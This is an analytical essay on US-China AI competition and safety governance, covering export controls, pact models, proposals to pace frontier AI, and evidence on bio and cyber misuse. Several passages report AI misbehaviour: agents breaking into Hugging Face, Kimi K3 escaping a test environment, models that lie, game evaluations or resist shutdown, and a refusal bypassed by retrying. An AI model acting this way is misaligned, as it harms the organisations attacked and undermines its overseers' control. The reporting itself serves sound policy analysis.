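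The reply is plausible, but it is a forecast about a policy that Washington has not followed. According to Reuters, a House committee said in November 2026 that the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China within six months. The Commerce Department's new chip rule, issued that month, is too recent to show whether tighter controls would lengthen the lead.

### Whether a leader would slow down

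A longer lead improves safety only if somebody uses the extra time to be more careful. American developers often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, but The Korea Times argues that the strongest pressure comes from one another. A two-year national lead over China gives little extra time to a company whose nearest American competitor is two weeks behind. To use the national lead for safety, the government would have to make all the companies slow down together. In September the heads of several of them said publicly that development should slow, but Trump cited the lead as his reason to keep going.

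One reply, based on Anthropic's argument, is that governments are most afraid of regulating when the race is close. A president who objects only to guardrails that would put his country second might therefore accept more of them with a two-year lead. Anthropic also held back Mythos without a government order, which shows that companies sometimes do this voluntarily. But the national lead was a matter of months at the time, so the case doesn't show that caution requires a long lead.

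The uses of a lead also conflict. Months spent on testing shorten the lead unless the rival also slows down, but the leverage McGuire describes requires Beijing to see a gap that is "wide and rapidly expanding". If the United States built up a 24-month lead and then held back its best models for a year, China could halve the gap in that time. A country far ahead also has less reason to accept the modest constraints that the bargain would require of it.

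McGuire could answer that export controls would slow China in the meantime, and that the United States has its own reasons not to build something it can't control. The United States could then give up some of its lead for safety without losing all its leverage. It would still have to decide how much and when. McGuire and Anthropic both give a target for the size of the lead, but neither says how much of it the United States should give up once it reaches that target.

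## The case for bargaining over safety and technology access together

McGuire would use the American lead to press China into an agreement. Others would give up part of that lead by offering China more access to American technology in return for restraint. They think it is a mistake to separate safety from competition, because a country that is behind in AI loses something by holding back and will want compensation.

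### What Beijing asks for

The Chinese government has asked for safety and access together since at least 2023, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the *Global AI Governance Initiative*. The initiative calls for AI that always stays under human control, tests matched to a system's level of risk, and joint action against misuse by terrorists. It also says that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It names no country, but the description fits American export controls.

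Two years later, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs covered both subjects in more detail. On safety, it calls on countries to share information about threats and develop emergency responses. On access, it calls on them to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and on the leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure and joint laboratories. It calls for the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology resources, so the ministry seems to accept that governments will keep some technology to themselves.

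Xi raised safety and access to technology together in July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, said that AI must always be under human control and called for early warning systems. In the next sentence, he said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identified the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Beijing has therefore become more publicly concerned about safety while still complaining about access.

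The day before the speech, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Vietnam, Iran and others signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organisation's stated purpose covers both AI cooperation and AI governance. Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, sees it as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. China supplies technology to those countries, so its demand for open access also helps its own companies.

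These texts present safety and access as parts of one fair system, but none says that China will withhold cooperation on safety until it gets chips. Chinese diplomats linked the two more closely in the 2024 Geneva talks by turning the discussion to export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw those talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, much like earlier climate dialogues, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

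Xiao's proposal to keep risk and competition apart shows that Chinese scholars don't simply repeat the official position. Mallaby, who works at an American think tank, makes the most explicit call for a trade. According to Domino Theory, he calls the chip controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact.

### Why linking two issues can help

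Bargaining over safety and chips together can produce a deal when each side cares most about a different thing. Suppose points measure how much each government values an outcome. If China promised not to publish the weights of its most dangerous models, China would lose 4 points and the United States would gain 6. If China got better chips, it would gain 7 points and the United States would lose 3. China would refuse a deal on safety alone, and the United States would refuse a deal on chips alone, because each would lose. If they trade the promise for the chips, each gains 3 points overall.

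These numbers are invented, and different numbers would give a different result. If American officials counted every point China gained as a point lost to the United States, their own gain would fall to zero. Linkage can overcome a difference in priorities, but it can't help governments that care only about relative gains.

The example does show that Sheehan's parallel approach gives China no new reason to take burdensome precautions. Triolo adds that controls can affect safety talks even when chips are not on the agenda. He argues that an American strategy that portrays Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue harder.

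### The nuclear precedent

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Mallaby suggested that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could become a model for negotiating AI safety within two or three years. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 on a treaty that would simply stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the weapons objected that it would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. Some of them had leverage, since American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade. Washington and Moscow revised the draft to add two articles, and the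 UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article III says that inspections must not hamper a country's economic or technological development. Article IV commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

Scholars disagree about the extent to which this was a bargain. Dane Swango, whose 2014 article Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that the United States had not committed to helping the countries that gave up weapons, and that it also shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. But he also records that even allies of the superpowers said they could not join unless they received something in return.

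The results are also hard to judge. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but protection by a nuclear-armed ally also gives countries a reason to go without. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue a bomb. One of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. The assistance may therefore spread dangerous skills, while the promise not to build weapons restrains their use.

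The treaty has another weakness as a precedent for the United States and China, because the main rivals of its time, the United States and the Soviet Union, were on the same side, bargaining with countries that had no nuclear weapons. McGuire points out that the two never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programmes, and he thinks the same rule should apply to advanced AI models.

### How a pact could enforce itself

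Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model to test whether a similar bargain could work between two states racing to develop AI. They named the model after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries keep their promises not to build nuclear weapons and helps them with civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, one state leads and the other, the laggard, is some number of discoveries behind. In each period, both decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries bring a steady benefit. The states split it if both have the discovery, and the leader keeps it all if the laggard doesn't. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI. The race then ends, and in every later period the state that reached it first gains and the other loses.

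Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. For each new discovery the leader makes, it gives the laggard one older discovery that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures. If each state's research has a 10% chance of failure per period, the pact reduces the average number of failures per period from 0.2 in a race to 0.1.

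No outside authority enforces this arrangement. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends for good and the states go back to acting on their own, usually by racing. This threat continues to deter cheating because sharing keeps the gap between them from growing. Regular cash payments can fail because they don't stop the gap from growing. A laggard that took money and did no research would fall further behind each year, until the leader no longer feared a race and stopped paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing before it was too late, and the leader would foresee that and stop paying even sooner, so the deal would never begin. If the leader made a single large payment instead, the laggard could keep the money and race anyway.

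The pact can also hold without perfect monitoring. It holds for some values of the costs and benefits in two extensions of the model, one where the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research and one where the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery. Secret research is less tempting, for instance, when transformative AI is probably far off or when failures are likely. Stafford and Trager still think real agreements would often need a way to detect cheating on a large scale.

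### How far behind the laggard can be

As the gap widens, the laggard becomes more willing to accept the pact because it is less likely to win a race, while the leader becomes less willing because it has less to fear from one. In one case that Stafford and Trager calculated, the pact works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard prefers to race if it is only one discovery behind, and the leader prefers to race if the gap is three or more.

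They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on high stakes. When they cut the penalty for losing the race to a quarter of its value in that case, no gap led to sharing, because the leader was no longer worried enough to share anything.

Under other conditions, a large gap does prevent a race. If ordinary advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own. If failures are harmful enough, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it gets, to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. But if ordinary advances are valuable enough compared with the harm from failures, both states race whatever the gap.

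The model supports McGuire's expectation that China will become more willing to negotiate as it falls further behind. But in the model, the same widening gap can also remove the leader's reason to offer anything. It is unclear which condition applies today, partly because the model counts discoveries and nobody knows how many discoveries make up an eight-month gap. If AI is rapidly becoming the largest driver of the global economy, as McGuire says, ordinary advances may already be too valuable for any pact of this kind.

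China would have a more basic objection, because the laggard in the model gives up transformative AI altogether. In its 2023 initiative, China claimed that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it seems unlikely to trade that right for older American technology.

### What a deal on chips would need

An actual deal would probably require less of China than the model does, but it would involve chips. Stafford and Trager count a decision not to impose export controls as a way of sharing technology. In their pact, though, the laggard has stopped its research, while chips are a tool for doing research. If China received more chips without accepting limits on what its companies built or released, it would race faster.

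Sheehan's warning about half-hearted concessions is convincing for open-ended work such as testing, where testers must keep looking for dangers that nobody has listed. It is less convincing for a single act that outsiders can observe, such as publishing or withholding a model's weights, where the company's enthusiasm makes no difference. A linked deal should therefore offer technology access in return for restraint that outsiders can observe, and leave improving testing to ordinary technical exchanges.

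MacCarthy and Schonander reject the trade this suggests, in which China would get more powerful chips in exchange for constraining its open models. They prefer understandings like the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, since neither country's restraint depended on the other's. But they would allow a separate dialogue on export controls, where negotiators could make the trade while the technical experts kept meeting whether or not it succeeded.

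McGuire fears that China would use the chips to catch up and then ignore its promises. To reduce that danger, the United States could deliver access in instalments and stop if China broke the agreement. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader might share everything it had discovered up to a certain date. Similarly, the United States could sell only chips a fixed number of generations behind the best. This would keep the gap in chip quality roughly constant, although China could still narrow the gap in models by buying more chips or using them better. China would also keep any chips it had already received. Renting out computing power would be safer for the United States because the owner of a data centre can cut off access, but the United States now restricts this too.

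China has its own reasons for suspicion. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. They would see a pact that restrained only Chinese companies as another attempt by a great power to protect its advantage, so any rule against publishing dangerous model weights would have to apply to American developers too.

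A bargain also has to secure safety measures that China would not take anyway. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to his company's. If the United States offered chips in exchange for such precautions, China would have a reason to delay new ones until it received the chips. A column in Jewish World Review also objects on principle that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips".

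Even a carefully limited deal would depend on the United States keeping its side. Washington approved limited sales of the H200 in January 2026, agreed with Beijing to a new dialogue on AI four months later, and tightened its chip rules again in November. A Chinese official offered licences in return for a lasting limit on open models would have to consider how long the licences would last.

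## The case that the race itself is the danger

Under a deal that traded chips for restraint, the United States and China would still build more capable AI systems as fast as the terms allowed. Some researchers, executives and lawmakers think this pace is the problem, so they want to govern how fast AI improves or how capable it becomes.

### How competition adds to the risk

Anthropic argues, in its case for a long lead, that a developer with close rivals may lose customers if it stops to test. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the contest for market share and investors' cash between a handful of unencumbered companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each do what is best for themselves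 end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

A badly behaved system can also do more harm as it becomes more capable, even if it becomes no more hostile. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did little economic damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that is no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dates are a guess, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

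This would matter less if developers already knew how to make very capable systems safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they don't. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. They point out that a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from code that developers write line by line, and that nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Current models still lie to users and find unintended ways to score well, despite their developers' best efforts.

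Scher and colleagues predict that developers, on their current track, will not solve the harder problems of superintelligence before somebody builds it. Amodei (2026) disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that it is possible to build AI safely and that his company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Competition and ignorance about safety are separate problems, although people who worry about the race often mention them together. A company with no rivals could test for as long as it liked, but it still wouldn't know how to make a superintelligence safe. A truce, or even the long American lead that McGuire wants, might therefore satisfy someone who worries mainly about haste, but people more worried about ignorance will want to limit capability no matter who is ahead.

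### Asking for the means to slow down

The mildest proposal came from employees of the leading AI developers, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

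The signatories wanted governments to have the option of a stop or a pause but did not call for either, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. In a company statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI likewise said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

The request is modest, but the people who made it know the technology well. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation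 accelerates*.

Pachocki and Clark later joined the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others in a September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. The loop would also make the shortage of time much worse, because three months of testing is manageable if a new generation of models arrives every year, but not if one arrives every month.

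### Amodei's three steps

The same feedback loop and the Hugging Face break-in persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress on 12 September. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

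Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working permanently inside each company. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* reports that the evaluators would get a desk, a pass, a company laptop and the tools that internal risk teams use, and could publish their findings without the company editing them. Amodei regards this as the key to verifying any promise about pace.

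Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. A model that could escape ordinary containment, for example, would need certification before its developer went further. Such an agreement between competitors could look like a cartel, so Amodei wants the US government to sponsor it and exempt it from antitrust law.

Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

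Amodei says pacing does not mean halting. In his November follow-up, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes American legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, his term for the feedback loop, and he wants to keep the export controls on China.

The New Indian Express objects that this plan would have the United States slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than the agreed pace slows American companies. But China has little reason to help with a plan meant to keep it behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

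It also matters whether companies slow research or only public release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a company's own test.

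Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is an objection to a pause that China does not join. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he and MIRI disagree mostly about what governments can be persuaded to do, and if he wouldn't, they disagree about whether careful work can make the technology safe enough.

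### A halt that includes everyone

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. So the two governments would form the first executive council and lead a coalition that tried to bring in all the others.

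The main limit would be on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. The upper limit is below the 2025 frontier, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

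To check this, the coalition would track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory, and inspect how their owners used them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find hidden chips. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project.

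Limits on computation alone would not be enough, because better methods let developers get the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take little more than 10²² in four years, so a training run small enough to escape monitoring could soon match one at today's prohibited limit. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into more capable general models. Scher and colleagues say bans on research are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limit last. They think inspectors could check compliance, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills and inspectors could interview them.

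They want the halt to last until researchers have a record of solving safety problems over many years, which could take decades. They admit that a halt would forgo benefits from better AI, give up the American lead, and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A reader who puts the chance at one in a million could reasonably reject the halt. Estimates of the risk vary widely and nobody can test them, but MIRI is not alone in giving a high one. Hinton puts the chance at 10 to 20% within thirty years, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

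### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and the reaction to Amodei's much milder plan supports this view. Within three days, The New Indian Express reports, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Bessent said of a Chinese lead in AI that "nothing else would matter". A government that believes this has no reason to slow down unless it is sure its rival will too.

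The Chinese response was also hostile. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto also reports Xi as saying that the call for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook". That is a second-hand report, and a newspaper's attack is weaker evidence than a government statement. The newspaper objects to American control of the technology, and Amodei's support for chip controls gives that objection some basis.

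MIRI's draft would address more of that complaint, since it would limit both countries equally and give China a seat on the governing council. But equal limits would also give up the American lead, which makes the draft even harder to reconcile with Trump's position.

People who want to separate risk from competition reply that smaller measures are available now. Xiao writes that "calls for sweeping cooperation frameworks may be unrealistic" and proposes narrow steps that build trust. Scher and colleagues would also start with confidence building and transparency, then add limits as political support grew. The Korea Times puts the slowdown first, as a precondition that would allow time to build verification, independent testing and incident monitoring. But neither government is likely to slow down before it can check on the other. Starting small also makes later limits harder to enforce,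 because AI chips spread and training methods improve while governments build trust.

### Small measures as an excuse

The worry is that governments and companies will adopt small measures instead of limits. A president could point to a hotline, or a company to its evaluators, as proof that somebody is dealing with the danger. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related criticism of Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect, he writes, because the government can impose serious penalties, and Amodei's evaluators have no such power behind them. He also notes that Amodei is not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

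Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but thinks practice is already falling short of the promise. He says the companies are not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, competition is weakening even a measure that does not change the pace of development.

There is less evidence that small measures have displaced larger ones. Trump rejected a slowdown in mid-September, and his government and China's agreed to set up an incident hotline only later that month, so the hotline can't explain his refusal. Some small measures would also make later limits easier. Enforcing a limit on the speed of AI development requires inspectors who know what a company is training, and embedded evaluators could do that job if a law gave them access and backed them with penalties. A hotline would help in a crisis, but it wouldn't show either government how fast the other was moving.

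Xiao and the people who want to slow the race agree on more than this dispute suggests. Both think that some risks threaten the United States and China alike, and Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Xiao also accepts much of the argument about haste, writing that when governments treat AI as a competition to win, "speed becomes the priority" and cooperation on risk suffers. But Xiao considers the term "race" misleading and hopes that officials can be persuaded to describe the relationship differently. A new description would do little for a developer who expects to lose customers by waiting.

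## Which risks are shared, and which can be reduced without limiting capability

Many precautions don't require a developer to wait and risk losing customers. How much safety conflicts with competition depends on the risk. To see where they conflict, it helps to ask whether the harm reaches both countries, whether each government wants the other to reduce the risk, and whether a country can reduce it without giving up capability or a strategy it uses to compete.

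When a risk is shared and can be reduced without limiting capability, each government can act alone. When reducing a shared risk would weaken a government's competitive position, governments need an agreement whose compliance they can verify, such as one to delay AI releases. A government that wants only its rival to hold back is negotiating over the competition itself.

| Risk | Does the harm reach both countries? | Does each government want the other to reduce it? | Can a country reduce it without giving up capability or strategy? |
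|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse by terrorists or criminals | Yes, if a pathogen spreads | Yes | Partly: companies can guard the models they host, but not published weights |
| Cyber misuse by terrorists or criminals | Often | Mostly | Partly: defenders need the same skills, and open weights win users |
| Accidents in critical infrastructure | Sometimes | Mostly | Mostly |
| AI agents acting outside their permitted scope | Yes, over the internet | Yes | Mostly, though tightly confined agents are less useful |
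| Loss of control | Yes, in severe cases | Only if both take it seriously | Unknown: it depends on whether testing and monitoring are enough |
| Military escalation by mistake | Yes | Yes | Partly: warnings cost little, but human approval can slow weapons |
| One state's deliberate use of AI against the other | Mainly the target | Yes, but each wants to keep the option for itself | No |

### Accidents, agents and loss of control

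Most accidents in critical infrastructure would stay in one country, like the self-driving car failures that Castro describes. MacCarthy and Schonander list ordinary causes: false statements by a model, defective code and mistaken recommendations. The harm spreads when both countries run the same faulty software, or when officials mistake a failure for an attack. Precautions fit well with competition here because power companies want reliable software, so a developer that supplies it has a better product. But a government planning for a possible war may not want every weakness in its rival's grid repaired.

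Agents that exceed their permissions cross borders more easily, since they act over the internet. Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent getting into websites without authorisation, in either country, would be a likely reason for one government to notify the other. Chinese models have this problem too. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, but didn't try to get into other companies' websites. Customers want agents that do only what they are told, so containing agents is usually good business. But an agent that must keep asking for permission can lose customers to one that completes the task without asking.

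Loss of control would threaten everyone, but a government will press its rival about it only if it believes the danger is real. China's AI safety framework now covers this risk, including models that resist being shut down, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Washington has been less consistent. Either country can test models for such behaviour without giving up much capability. But if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, testing won't be enough and the only remedy will be to limit capability. Nobody can yet answer the table's last question for this risk, because the answer depends on unsolved technical problems.

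### Military mistakes and deliberate attacks

The United States and China would both lose from a war started by a machine's mistake. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Each country gives up little by doing so, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. They would give up more by requiring human approval in drone combat or missile defence, where the side that reacts faster may win. Communicating about incidents is easier to accept because neither country has to give up a weapon to do it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

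Each government wants the other to stop using AI to deliberately harm it, but wants to keep the ability to do the same. Export controls that China proposed in October 2026 fit this pattern. Ding and Anderson report that the draft would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The ban would not stop Chinese agencies from using such tools. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, an organisation that tracks hacking in Asia, said that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets.

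### Why misuse looks like the easy case

Preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI seems the natural place to start cooperating, since neither government wants to arm them. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors "perhaps most promising" as an area for early cooperation. The chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 called for joint work against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

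Some of this work would require neither country to give up much. Xiao suggests that they cooperate against fraud and make their watermarking systems, which label AI-generated content, compatible with each other. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and ban the people who make them, with little loss to ordinary customers.

Bessent's aim is much harder to reconcile with open-weight models, because publishing a model's weights makes it available to anyone, including terrorists. MacCarthy and Schonander say that almost all Chinese models are open. The risk depends on what a malicious person can do with an open model, and the evidence on that differs between biology and hacking.

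### What the biology trial found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to also use leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no significant effect on its main measure.

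This is only mildly reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a slight hindrance or a substantial help.

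Models have also improved since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A trained biologist might benefit more from a model than a beginner does. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models exceeded its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%. But answering questions well doesn't show that a model can help someone keep cells alive. People in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

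The trial also supplied equipment and materials that a terrorist would have to obtain. Governments can make these harder to get, for instance by checking who orders synthetic DNA, without weakening either country's position in the AI competition. This defence against biological attacks would still work after a dangerous model's weights were public, though a good enough model might help people evade the checks.

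### What open models can do in cyberspace

A cyberattacker needs no laboratory, so the model itself matters more. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two open Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

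AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges are also easier to attack than a well-protected network because nobody is defending them.

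The best closed models had pulled ahead by then. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, after Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon completed a simulated network attack too, in a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, the article adds. The exercises may not have been equally hard, so this doesn't show that Kimi K3 had caught up with the closed models.

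Another part of that evaluation suggests it hadn't. The institutes asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but failed at the hardest levels. The American models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures the models' skill rather than what the public can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the work.

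Users can often remove an open model's safeguards, including its training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI got it to comply without removing any safeguards, by trying again a few times. One long attack run on a cyber range also cost much less with V4-Pro, an estimated $1.19 compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

### Two governments that favour open models

China's developers publish weights to win users, and the government has encouraged them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into Xi's call in July to "encourage open source". In the same speech, Xi asked for AI to be secure and controllable, and Chinese regulators have long insisted on pursuing development and security together. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

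The US government also encourages open models and says in its AI Action Plan that they have "geostrategic value", as MacCarthy and Schonander note. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly didn't cover open ones as of August 2026.

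Open models are also useful for defence. Organisations can run them without sending sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the OpenAI agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web answers that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

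### How long one country's restrictions would last

If an American company withholds a dangerous model while Chinese companies keep releasing open models, the restriction works until an open model matches the withheld model's dangerous capabilities. The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, on an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method counts a statistical tie as catching up. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

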